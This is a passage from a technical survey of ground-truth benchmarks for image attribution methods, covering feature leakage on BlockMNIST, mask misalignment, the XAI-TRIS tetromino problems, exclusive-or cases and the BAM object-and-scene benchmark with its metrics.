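Shah and colleagues tried five other methods on BlockMNIST: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion. In their example maps, all five marked both the digit and the null block, but they marked only the digit when it was always on top. The occlusion result suggests that covering the null block changed the model's score, even though it rarely changed the answer. If so, a faithful map should give the null block some importance.

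The leak largely disappeared after adversarial training, in which a network learns from images with small alterations chosen to make it fail. The gradient maps for both kinds of network then marked only the digit. The other five methods did not leak on these networks either.

The ten-number images suggest a reason. Shah and colleagues allowed the adversary to change each number by up to 0.35. For a linear model with five weights of 1, the adversary can lower the score of a positive example from 1 to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which gives the wrong answer. For the network $g$, the signal falls to 0.65 and the empty places reach only $-0.35$, which is too small to pass the threshold of $\tfrac12$, so the score is 0.15 and the answer is still right. A network that resists such attacks has to ignore small values in empty places, and ignoring them also stops the leak. The attribution map of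 the network that Shah and colleagues trained against this adversary marked only the signal.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, give a more general argument. They define an image's signal as the smallest set of pixels that leaves the remaining pixels, the distractor, independent of the label. They prove that an ideal classifier, which computes the exact probability of each class, has no gradient on the distractor. A network that classifies every image correctly may still have a gradient there, because it can respond to changes that never occur in the images. Srinivas and colleagues propose that robust training suppresses such responses and so makes a network more like the ideal classifier. They support this with experiments but do not prove it.

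Later measurements show that robustness does not always remove the leak. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) measured the size of the Integrated Gradients attributions in the null block, averaged over many images. It compared standard training with two kinds of adversarial training, one that finds each alteration in a single step and one that uses many small steps. It also tested a penalty on large gradients and a new penalty of its own:

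| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.66 | 99.1% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial, single step | 3.32 | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial, many steps | 2.31 | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Penalty on gradients | 3.46 | 94.6% | 83.5% |
| New penalty | 2.26 | 93.1% | 85.4% |

The network with single-step adversarial training resisted this attack slightly better than the one with the new penalty, but leaked much more. Even the best results left well over half of the original leakage. However, the measure does not divide by the map's total importance, so a network whose scores are all smaller would appear to leak less.

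Standard networks still leak in recent tests. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found a leakage of 3.60 for a standard network and reduced it to 2.42 by editing the weights of selected layers. The edit used a single cleaned example and lowered accuracy slightly, from 99.17% to 99.03%.

Adversarial training may also improve maps for reasons other than leakage. In *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding using Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adversarial training brought gradient maps closer to the known answer on synthetic brains with 3-by-3-pixel active squares. Each class had its own template of active squares, so the improvement apparently did not depend on the squares moving.

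Shah and colleagues found a similar contrast between standard and robust networks on photographs, using a variant of ROAR. They trained new networks on only the top-ranked pixels and others on only the bottom-ranked ones. For standard ResNets on two photograph collections, the top-ranked pixels gave lower accuracy than the bottom-ranked ones when fewer than about 40% of pixels remained. For adversarially trained networks, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy, as they should. Leakage could explain the contrast, but the photographs have no known predictive region, and retraining has the same weaknesses here as in ROAR.

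### One fixed square and one that shifts

Registration noise is smaller than the jump from one block to another, and it made little difference in an experiment by Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*. They made 10,000 images of 112 by 112 pixels, half "healthy" and half "patients". All the images contained blurred random noise. The patient images also had a fixed square in the centre and a second square at either the lower right or the upper left, which shifted at random by up to 5 pixels in each direction. Both types of patient had the same label.

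Baumgartner and colleagues scored the maps by their normalised cross-correlation with the true squares:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.36 |
| CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM | 0.48 |
| VA-GAN, their own method | 0.94 |

Guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients tended to mark only the central square, and mostly its edges. CAM usually marked both squares, though coarsely. It needed a slightly different network, in which each cell of the last layer received input from an area of only 39 by 39 pixels. Many cells therefore did not receive input from both squares, which may have helped CAM mark the squares separately.

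Baumgartner and colleagues say the maps favoured the central square because it was in every patient image, whereas the second square could be in either of two places. They report that the shifts had no notable effect on the outcome, so shifting does not explain why the maps missed the second square. The central square is enough to identify every patient, so the low scores may partly reflect a reference that marks more than the network used.

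VA-GAN scored highly because it learns to produce a map that, when added to a patient image, makes the image look healthy. The map therefore shows how the two classes differ rather than how a particular classifier tells them apart. It should mark both squares even if a classifier needs only one.

A fairer test of registration noise would put two squares in every patient image, one fixed and one shifting, and gradually increase the range of the shifts. The experimenter could then remove each square in turn to check how much the network relies on it.

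### A rectangle that moves only in the test

In *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023) moved the object only after training. They added a green rectangle to the bottom right corner of half the photographs in a collection of German traffic signs, then trained VGG16, ResNet50 and a smaller convolutional network to detect it. The rectangle's size and position stayed the same throughout training, and all three networks exceeded 99% accuracy.

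One study compared 13 attribution methods by precision among the top pixels. With the rectangle in its usual place, the plain gradient scored 0.90 on VGG16 and 0.81 on ResNet50, while Fast-CAM, a method that combines maps from several layers, scored 0.49 and 0.65. Four pairs of methods have scores identical to four decimal places on all three networks, so the published results probably contain an error, and small differences in the ranking are unreliable.

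Szczepankiewicz and colleagues then enlarged the rectangle, moved it or added noise, and compared example maps from the small network by eye. When they enlarged it, six methods still marked only the original small area: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Eigen Grad-CAM. The other seven marked a larger area, closer to the rectangle's new size. Moving the rectangle produced a similar split. They considered the first six methods better because they had designed the training to tie the networks to one exact place and size. For the same reason, they scored the altered images against the original position.

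This reference is correct only if the network depends on that place. If the network detects green anywhere in the image, an accurate map follows the rectangle, and one that stays in the corner is misleading. The networks trained on BlockMNIST-Top mostly failed when the digit moved, but a bright green rectangle is much easier to recognise than a handwritten digit. The network's score for "rectangle" can help show which kind of network it is. If the score stays high after the move, the network has probably found the rectangle in its new place. If it falls to the level of an image with no rectangle, the network depends on the corner.

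One advantage of the fixed position is that a correct map has a definite place to mark in an image without the rectangle, namely the empty corner. On the small network, the same six methods marked that corner, while most of the others marked apparently random structures.

### How misalignment lowers the score

Even if the network and the map are both perfect, a mask in slightly the wrong place lowers the score. Suppose a map marks exactly a square object $w$ pixels wide, but the mask is $s$ pixels to one side. The share of importance inside the mask and the intersection over union are then

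$$\text{share} = \frac{w-s}{w}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{w-s}{w+s}$$

The same error does much more damage to a small object:

| Misalignment | Score | 20-pixel square | 8-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels sideways | Share inside the mask | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 pixels sideways | Intersection over union | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| 5 pixels sideways | Earth mover's distance | 5 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 5 pixels sideways and 5 down | Intersection over union | 0.39 | 0.08 |

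If the offsets vary at random by up to 5 pixels in each direction and the mask stays fixed, a perfect map has an average share of 0.75 for the larger square and 0.43 for the smaller one. An experimenter who didn't know about the offsets might conclude that the method cannot find small objects.

Domeniconi and colleagues include very small shapes in their benchmark because coarse maps have difficulty with them. Their computer-drawn shapes come with exact masks. With hand-drawn masks, or one mask for all images, a low score could come from either a coarse map or a misplaced mask. A mask can also become misaligned if software crops or resizes the image without doing the same to the mask.

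One remedy is to widen the mask by the largest possible offset. A correct map then always falls inside the mask, but a map that misses the object entirely can too. A margin of 5 pixels on every side enlarges the mask about fivefold for the 8-pixel square, from 64 to 324 pixels, but only slightly more than doubles it for the 20-pixel square, from 400 to 900 pixels. The earth mover's distance needs no margin and treats the two squares alike.

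An experimenter can also test whether a map follows the object without using a mask. If $T$ shifts an image by a few pixels, the map $A$ should shift with it:

$$A(Tx) = T A(x)$$

*DAVE* (2026) uses this condition to separate the part of a vision transformer's map that moves with the picture from the part that does not. Vision transformers add a position code to each patch of the picture. The test is fair only if the shift barely changes the network's score. A map with cells 32 pixels wide is too coarse to follow a 5-pixel shift exactly, even if it marks the right object.

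### Aligning and averaging brain maps

Brains differ in size and shape, and the head's position varies between scans. Researchers therefore register the scans, which means moving, turning and sometimes stretching each one to match a common template. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that this puts each brain region in roughly the same place for everyone. Researchers need this alignment to average the attribution maps of many people or calculate which regions matter most.

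An attribution map has to stay aligned with its scan. For example, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) registered the test scans to an atlas of 95 brain regions and applied the same transformations to the attribution maps, which made it possible to compare the importance of the same region in different people.

Registration is never perfect, and the remaining errors blur the average. If every map marks its object perfectly, the average of $N$ maps at pixel $u$ is the fraction of scans in which the object covers that pixel:

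$$\bar A(u) = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} m(u - \delta_n)$$

Here $m$ is the object's mask on the template and $\delta_n$ is the registration error in scan $n$. Suppose the errors are spread evenly over all offsets of up to 5 pixels in each direction. The average for a 20-pixel square has a core of 10 by 10 pixels with the full value of 1, surrounded by a border where the values fall to 0. An 8-pixel square has no such core, because no pixel lies inside it in every scan. Its highest average value is $(8/11)^2 \approx 0.53$, and its nonzero values cover 18 by 18 pixels. A researcher who kept only values above 0.6 would see the larger region but not the smaller one, although the network used both and every individual map was correct.

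Errors in aligning images can also make the reference inaccurate. Baumgartner and colleagues tested their method, VA-GAN, on 50 people who had progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. For the reference, they aligned each person's earlier and later scans and subtracted one from the other. If the alignment is off by one pixel, an edge between tissue of brightness 0.2 and tissue of brightness 0.8 leaves a line of brightness 0.6 in the difference image, even if the tissue has not changed. Correlations with this reference were low for every method: 0.27 for VA-GAN, 0.13 for Integrated Gradients and 0.05 for guided backpropagation. Baumgartner and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from these figures, because the reference is noisy and may include changes that the disease did not cause, such as ageing.

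Averaging maps across images can also hide feature leakage. In BlockMNIST, correct maps mark the top block in half of the images and the bottom block in the other half, so their average marks both equally. Leaking maps that mark both blocks equally in every image have exactly the same average. A plausible average map is therefore no evidence that the individual maps are right, and a benchmark has to score each map against its own mask before averaging the scores.

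## When the class is carried by shape and combination

In some benchmarks, a single pixel can identify the class, as when a square is bright in one class and dark in the other. Structural-encoding noise is variation in how pixels encode the class, so that the label depends on their form or arrangement and no single pixel value identifies a class. For example, a T-shape may sometimes lie on its side. The mask can still be exact, but an attribution map has to assign each pixel its own number, even if the pixel is uninformative without the others.

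### Four problems with a T and an L

*XAI-TRIS* uses two tetrominoes, a T and an L, in greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each dataset has 40,000 images, including 2,000 for testing. In most problems, a shape consists of four blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and covers 256 of the image's 4,096 pixels. The four problems are listed here by how little a single pixel reveals about the class.

In the linear problem, class 0 has a T near the top left and class 1 has an L near the bottom right, always in the same places. Each image is $\alpha Ha + (1-\alpha)G\eta$, where $a$ is the picture of the shape, $H$ blurs its edges, $\eta$ is random noise, $G$ either smooths the noise or leaves it unchanged, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the shape relative to the noise. A pixel in the T's place is brighter on average in class 0, so a weighted sum of pixels can separate the classes.

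The multiplicative problem has the same shapes in the same places, but they scale the noise instead of adding to it:

$$x = (1 - \alpha\, Ha) \odot G\eta$$

Both the noise and its product with the shape average zero, so every pixel has the same average brightness in both classes. Only the spread differs. If the shape scales the noise by 0.7, for example, values of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.35 and −0.35.

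In the problem with moved shapes, the T or L appears at a random position, rotated by a random multiple of 90 degrees. The blocks are only 4 by 4 pixels, so each shape has about 12,000 possible placements. Away from the edges, the T and the L cover every pixel equally often, so only the arrangement of neighbouring pixels distinguishes the classes.

The exclusive-or problem puts two shapes, a T and an L, at fixed places in every image and either adds or subtracts each one. The shapes have the same sign in class 0 and opposite signs in class 1, so even a whole shape gives no information about the class without the other. The complex rules in SMERF also used combinations, but they depended on the presence or absence of letters and boxes.

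### How visible the shapes had to be

The filter that smooths the noise has a width of 10 pixels, which gives neighbouring noise pixels a correlation of about 0.998. *XAI-TRIS* trains a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum of pixels, a multilayer perceptron with four layers, and a convolutional network with four convolutional layers. For each dataset, it looks for a signal strength $\alpha$ that gives at least 80% accuracy. In the table, each cell lists the three backgrounds in the order white noise, smoothed noise and greyscale ImageNet photographs:

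| Problem | Signal strength $\alpha$ | Perceptron accuracy (%) | Convolutional network accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.03 / 0.02 / 0.1 | 87.9 / 100 / 86.2 | 90.1 / 99.9 / 93.9 |
| Multiplicative | 0.64 / 0.04 / 0.3 | 85.8 / 89.2 / 91.2 | 100 / 98.5 / 91.3 |
| Moved and rotated | 0.575 / 0.375 / 0.6 | 88.9 / 99.5 / 92.0 | 100 / 100 / 99.9 |
| Exclusive or | 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.2 | 99.9 / 100 / 99.9 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

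Logistic regression reached 87.5 to 100% accuracy on the linear problem but did no better than chance on the others. The exclusive-or problem could be learned from much weaker shapes than the problem with moved shapes, so it was not the hardest to learn, even though its single pixels give the least information about the class.

The signal strengths make the shapes very unequal in visibility. *XAI-TRIS* scales the shapes and the noise to the same total strength before adding them. Ignoring the blurred edges, a shape of $k$ pixels therefore stands out from white noise by

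$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{4096}{k}}$$

standard deviations of the noise. This is about 0.12 for the linear problem and about 11 for the moved shapes. A viewer would hardly see the fixed T, but could not miss the moved one.

*XAI-TRIS* advises taking the results for moved shapes "with a pinch of salt" because the shapes had to be very visible for the networks to reach the required accuracy, whereas real objects usually stand out much less. The perceptron seems to be why the shapes had to be so visible, since the convolutional network was already at 100% on white noise. An alternative would be to use one signal strength for every problem and accept that some networks won't reach the required accuracy.

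### Sixteen methods against an edge filter

*XAI-TRIS* compares 16 attribution methods, including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME and four versions of SHAP. Two others, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, estimate from the training data which patterns carry the signal. An attribution method should at least beat four further maps that don't use the network at all: random values, the image itself with negative values set to zero, and two edge filters, Sobel and Laplace.

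The scores are precision among the top pixels, the share of importance inside the mask, and the earth mover's distance converted so that 1 is best. The comparison uses absolute values and only images that the networks classified correctly. In many settings the share was at most 0.5, so half or more of the importance fell outside the correct region. The exceptions were on moved shapes with the convolutional network, where layer-wise relevance propagation averaged above 0.8 on white noise and photographs, as did Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP on white noise. The earth mover's score separated the methods poorly because random maps averaged about 0.7 for moved shapes and 0.875 for the others.

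In most settings, scores were lower and more variable on smoothed noise than on white noise. The drop was clearest in the share for moved shapes. On smoothed noise, example maps for the logistic regression and the perceptron showed halos around the shapes. *XAI-TRIS* attributes the drop to suppressors in the background close to the shapes. However, weaker shapes could also have lowered the scores, since the shapes were weaker on smoothed noise in every problem except exclusive or.

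Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, provide better evidence that the correlations matter. They used an 8 by 8 pixel version of the benchmark, where precision again fell on smoothed noise. They then transformed the same images to remove the correlations between pixels, and retrained the networks. Averaged over methods and problems, three of the five transformations brought the scores almost back to the level for white noise. The gains varied between attribution methods. The transformations also amplify fine detail, so some of the gain may come from shapes that stand out more.

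On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all the attribution methods, both for moved shapes and for exclusive or. The filter compares each pixel with its four neighbours. On white noise, its output has a standard deviation about 4.5 times that of the noise. On smoothed noise the ratio is only about 0.014, because neighbouring pixels are almost equal, so little remains in the output except the edges of the shapes. The filter would draw the same map for an untrained network, so a high score on these images does not prove that a method reveals anything about the model.

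No method was best in every setting. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem but poorly on moved shapes. They did best on exclusive or, where both shapes are in the same places in every image, so one fixed pattern is always correct. LIME failed in every setting at this image size. Maps for the convolutional network were better on moved shapes, while maps for the perceptron were relatively better on the multiplicative and exclusive-or problems. The two networks had almost the same accuracy on exclusive or.

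### A smaller version with different masks

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, repeated the test on 8 by 8 pixel images with white noise, where each shape has four pixels. The network was a convolutional one with only 234 weights. The table gives the intersection over union with the mask:

| Map | Linear | Multiplicative | Moved and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
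| Plain gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.181 | 0.165 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.113 | 0.014 | 0.098 |
| Average squared gradient | 0.235 | 0.337 | 0.080 |

Oddly, Integrated Gradients did much better on moved shapes than on fixed ones, partly because of the mask. In the linear problem, the absence of an L at the bottom right is as informative as the presence of a T at the top left, so *XAI-TRIS* counts both places as correct in every image. Katakam counts only the shape that is present, so a map that rightly marks both places can reach an overlap of at most 0.5.

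On the multiplicative problem, Integrated Gradients scored below a random map. Katakam attributes this to noisy gradients along the path. A simpler explanation is that the method multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, here zero, and the shape pulls its pixels towards zero. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which don't multiply by pixel values, did better.

The last row is one of Katakam's own proposals, the squared gradient averaged over all the training images. It gives the same map for every image, yet it scored best on the multiplicative problem by a wide margin. On moved shapes it was barely better than random. This is one reason to include moved shapes even though they are too visible.

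### EXACT and the outlines of lesions

*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype platform for comparing new attribution methods under the same conditions. Users download training images and a trained network, then upload the code for their method. The platform runs the code on hidden test images, calculates the three scores from *XAI-TRIS* and lists the results on a leaderboard. At the time, the developers had tested the prototype only with the tetrominoes.

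Hidden test images stop users from submitting the masks, but a method can still ignore the network, as the Laplace filter does, and *XAI-TRIS* has public code for generating more practice images. A leaderboard would also need a check that the maps depend on the model, such as the comparison with a randomised network.

The plans for the platform also include a medical form of structural encoding. Each brain scan has three to five artificial lesions, either all regular or all irregular in outline, and the network has to say which. A lesion's compactness is

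$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{p^2}$$

where $A$ is its area and $p$ its perimeter. A circle has a compactness of 1 and a square 0.79. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same kind of scan and give the limits as at least 0.8 for regular lesions and at most 0.4 for irregular ones. A rectangle would have to be almost six times as long as it is wide to fall below 0.4. The class is thus in the outline, but the mask covers the whole lesion.

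### Exclusive or, worked through

Let $s_T$ be $+1$ if an image has an added T and $-1$ if it has a subtracted one, and let $s_L$ do the same for the L. All four combinations are equally common:

| T | L | $s_T s_L$ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| added | added | +1 | 0 |
| subtracted | subtracted | +1 | 0 |
| added | subtracted | −1 | 1 |
| subtracted | added | −1 | 1 |

Among the images with an added T, half belong to class 0, and the same is true of those with a subtracted T. Hence

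$$P(y = 0 \mid s_T) = P(y = 0 \mid s_L) = \tfrac12, \qquad \text{but } s_T \text{ and } s_L \text{ together determine } y$$

Any definition that calls a feature important only if it is statistically related to the label on its own would therefore leave the correct map empty. *XAI-TRIS* cites such a definition and treats it as equivalent to its own for this problem, which is wrong if one applies it pixel by pixel. What saves the benchmark is a second clause, which also accepts features that are associated with the label by construction. In practice, the correct region is simply every pixel where the blurred shapes are not zero:

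$$\mathcal F^+ = \{\, d : (Ha)_d \neq 0 \,\}$$

For exclusive or, this covers both shapes in every image.

A natural repair would be to call a pixel important if it helps to predict the label once other pixels are known. That admits the shapes, but it also admits suppressors, which help in exactly this way. Gjølbye and colleagues have an example with three features that contains both:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \operatorname{sign}(s_1 s_2)$$

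The signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the disturbance $d$ are independent random numbers centred on zero. Each of the three features alone is independent of the label. The best classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$, which needs all three. One definition separates $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $x_3$ by counting a feature only if it belongs to a smallest possible set that predicts the label. The pair $x_1, x_2$ is such a set because together they predict the label, though imperfectly, and neither predicts it alone. Adding $x_3$ improves the prediction, but $x_3$ paired with either of the others does not predict the label, so it does not count.

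Gradient maps do not make this distinction. In terms of the signals, the gradient of the best classifier's score is

$$(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$$

When $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = -1$, the local weights are $(-1, 2, 3)$, so the disturbance, which is the third entry, gets the most importance. The same happens whenever the two signals have opposite signs, as they do in every example of one class. Gjølbye and colleagues' PatternLocal method combines the local weights with the correlations in the data, and in this example it reduces the third entry to zero.

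On the tetrominoes, PatternLocal beat the other attribution methods on exclusive or and on moved shapes, but edge filters matched or beat it for moved shapes on smoothed noise. Gjølbye and colleagues had also tuned the methods' settings against the masks, which is impossible for photographs that have no mask. On the brain scans with artificial lesions, PatternLocal's complete maps did worse than those of Integrated Gradients, with an earth mover's error of 0.166 compared with 0.101. PatternLocal did better on this measure only when the comparison was restricted to the most important regions.

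A map can also miss the shapes because of how the network computes the answer. Suppose a network adds the signs, $u = s_T + s_L$, and calculates

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u - 1) - \tfrac12$$

The score is $\tfrac12$ if the signs agree and $-\tfrac12$ if they differ, so the network is always right. For an image with opposite signs, $u = 0$ and both ReLUs are off, so the gradient is zero for both shapes. Removing one shape changes $u$ to $+1$ or $-1$, which leaves the score at $-\tfrac12$. Integrated Gradients with an empty image as its baseline also gives zero everywhere, because the empty image has the same score. Both shapes still matter, because reversing the sign of either one would change the answer. None of these methods would have this problem with a network that computed the product $s_T s_L$ directly.

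Katakam reports that all methods fail on exclusive or and argues that gradients cancel on average. Signed gradients do cancel on average, but not in the map of a single image. The published scores are also suspect, because many of the intersection-over-union values are negative, which is impossible. The masks probably contain $-1$ for subtracted shapes. That would explain why the average squared gradient, whose peak is in the same place for every image, hit the target in 49.7% of images. The peak may always lie on a shape but count as a hit only when that shape is added. These results are therefore weak evidence that the methods fail.

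Tests on logical formulas, which avoid the complications of images and masks, give mixed results. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (2025) measured how often the top-ranked inputs were exactly the relevant ones. With Shapley values, this happened in 88% of cases for "and" but only 69% for exclusive or. B-ReX, another method tested, was correct in every case for exclusive or, but in only 64% of cases when the formula joined two exclusive-ors with "and".

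### An answer spread over several outputs

Exclusive or spreads the class over two places in the image. A network can also spread its answer over several outputs, and an attribution method then needs a single number to explain. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, show how much depends on the choice of that number. The left half of each image contains stripes whose position encodes an angle $\theta$, and the right half contains stripes whose contrast encodes a magnitude $m$. On the left, a single pixel's brightness generally fits two angles, so the network has to compare pixels.

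One branch of the network receives only the left half and another only the right half. Together they produce two outputs:

$$z = (m \sin\theta,\; m\cos\theta)$$

A fixed formula then turns the two outputs into an angle. The magnitude multiplies both outputs equally and cancels, so the right half cannot change the predicted angle, whatever the network has learned. The reference region is therefore more certain than in most benchmarks with trained networks.

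The obvious way to get one number is to add the outputs. The sum and its derivatives are

$$s = m(\sin\theta + \cos\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = m(\cos\theta - \sin\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial m} = \sin\theta + \cos\theta$$

For $m = 1$, the sum responds as follows:

| Angle | Response to the angle | Response to the magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0 | 1.41 |
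| 90° | −1 | 1 |
| 135° | −1.41 | 0 |

At 45°, a small turn raises one output as fast as it lowers the other, so the sum stays the same. A gradient map of the sum therefore leaves the relevant left half blank and marks only the right. Weighting the outputs differently only moves the problem to another angle. Bin Zaqy and Bent prove that every smooth single score computed from the outputs has at least two such points for each length of the output vector.

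The effect was measured on a version of the task with rotations in three dimensions, coded over four outputs. For the 52 of 2,000 test images closest to a blind spot, only 0.495 of the importance in maps of the summed outputs fell on the relevant half, about the same as chance. Far from the blind spots, the share was about 0.96.

Combining the sizes of the separate gradients, $\sqrt{g_1^2 + g_2^2}$, avoids the blind spots but lets the magnitude back in. With this choice, Grad-CAM put 0.498 of its importance on the relevant half for angles, and 0.281 for directions in three dimensions. The remedy is to compute the gradient of the predicted angle itself:

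$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x} = \frac{z_2\, \partial z_1/\partial x - z_1\, \partial z_2/\partial x}{z_1^2 + z_2^2}$$

The share on the relevant half was then 1.000, as it has to be when the right half cannot affect the angle.

Two completely separate branches are an extreme case. When Bin Zaqy and Bent trained a single network on the whole image, the choice of target changed Grad-CAM's share by at most 0.007, though this network was also deeper. In 35 further runs, they gradually let the magnitude branch use more information from the left half, and the advantage of explaining the angle shrank from 0.633 to 0.395 for gradient maps.

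Ordinary classifiers have a similar problem. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a background pixel that raises all the scores equally doesn't affect the prediction, but an attribution map for one class score will still highlight it. In a two-class benchmark, explaining the difference between the two scores removes this error.

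## The same image under two different labels

Even if a background never changes a network's answers, it often shifts the scores a little, so it is hard to be sure any region has exactly zero importance. Comparing two networks avoids the need for such a region. One network learns to name the object in each composite image, and the other learns to name the scene behind it from the same images. A dog pasted into a bedroom should affect the object network more, so a good attribution method should give the dog more importance in that network's map, even if the dog also slightly affects the scene network.

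### Relative importance

Suppose the two networks compute the scores

$$S_{\text{object}} = 4o + b, \qquad S_{\text{scene}} = o + 4b$$

where $o$ is a property of the object and $b$ a property of the scene, each either $-1$ or $1$. As in the earlier example with birds and dogs, both networks are always right, although the irrelevant part of the image affects their scores. But changing $o$ from $-1$ to $1$ raises the object network's score by 8 and the scene network's score by only 2, so the order is clear even though neither value is zero.

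The comparison also detects maps that don't depend on the network. An edge filter could score well against the masks in *XAI-TRIS*, but it produces the same map for both networks, so the difference is zero.

### How BAM is built

BAM, the best-known benchmark of this kind, first appeared as *BIM* (Yang and Kim, 2019). Yang and Kim took ten kinds of object from COCO and ten kinds of scene from MiniPlaces, a collection of photographs of places. They scaled each object to between a third and a half the size of the scene and pasted it at a random position. This gave 100,000 images, about 1,000 for each combination of object and scene. The software's PyPI page, *BAM*, lists 90,000 of them for training and 10,000 for validation.

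Each image has an object label and a scene label. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps predict the other. Both networks are ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, with all layers then fine-tuned on the composites.

To check what the networks used, Yang and Kim removed one part of the test images at a time. They either replaced the scene with grey or showed the original scene without the object:

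| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 93.6% |

Without the part it was supposed to use, each network did about as well as guessing, which gives 10% with ten classes. Removing the irrelevant part left about 98% of the correct answers unchanged. The object network was slightly more accurate on a grey background than on the scenes, so the scenes seem to have interfered with it a little.

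Yang and Kim also compared each network's output with and without the irrelevant part, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities. When both answers were right, the median divergence was about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. They conclude that the irrelevant part provides no evidence for the prediction. If they computed the divergence from softmax probabilities, as is usual, that conclusion is too strong, because a confident network's scores can change with almost no effect on those probabilities. With two classes, a fall in the winning margin from 20 to 18 gives a divergence of only about $10^{-8}$. The comparison between the networks only requires that the dog matter far more to one than to the other, and the accuracies do show this.

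### Making a dog more or less important

In a further set of ten scene networks, the dog's importance varies. Yang and Kim pasted dogs into one class of scene for the first network, into two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forests always contained dogs. If $m$ equally common classes contain a dog in every image and the others never do, then

$$P(\text{bamboo forest} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac1m$$

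When $m = 1$, the dog is enough to identify the scene as a bamboo forest. When $m = 2$, it narrows the scene to two candidates. When $m = 10$, the probability of a bamboo forest given the dog is one tenth, the same as without the image.

Removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% for the first network, but only from 95% to 93% for the tenth. The drop stayed near 20 percentage points for the first few networks, then shrank abruptly to near zero for the last few. The dog's importance therefore had roughly two levels rather than ten, so a method could follow the trend fairly well just by telling those two levels apart.

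### Three measures

All three measures start from the average importance of the pixels in a region $M$, the place where the object is or would be:

$$g(f,x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} a_i(f,x)$$

Here $a_i(f,x)$ is the importance of pixel $i$ in the map for network $f$ and image $x$. Yang and Kim use only positive values, because they want to find regions that a map wrongly marks as important. They also leave out images that the network misclassified.

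The model contrast score is the difference between the object network $f_o$ and the scene network $f_s$, averaged over many images:

$$\text{MCS} = \mathbb E_x\big[g(f_o,x)\big] - \mathbb E_x\big[g(f_s,x)\big]$$

Higher scores are better. For the graded series, the same formula compares each scene network with the one trained on dogs in all ten classes.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It compares an image $x_n$ that contains an object with the same scene $b_n$ without it:

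$$\text{IDR} = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\big[g(f_s,x_n) < g(f_s,b_n)\big]$$

The scenery behind the object could help identify the scene, but the object cannot, so an attribution map should give that part of the image less importance when the object covers it. The rate is the share of images for which this is true, and the rest count as false positives.

The input independence rate measures whether a map stays the same when an added patch leaves the network's output almost unchanged:

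$$\text{IIR} = \frac1N \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf 1\left[\frac{|g(f,b_n+\delta_n) - g(f,b_n)|}{g(f,b_n)} < t\right]$$

Yang and Kim set $t$ to 0.1, because they judged by eye that a change of more than 10% was usually visible. To make the patch $\delta$, they start from a picture of a dog and adjust its pixels step by step to reduce

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 - \eta\|\delta\|^2 + \mathcal R(\delta)$$

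The first term keeps the network's scores the same, and the second stops the patch from fading. The last term keeps the pixel values within the valid range and the changes inside the region. In one example, the squared change in the scores was only 0.2, although the dog was clearly visible.

The measures can disagree, as these made-up values for one image show:

| Average importance of the region | Method A | Method B |
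|---|---|---|
| Object network, dog present | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Scene network, dog present | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Scene network, no dog | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Scene network, patch added | 0.40 | 0.105 |

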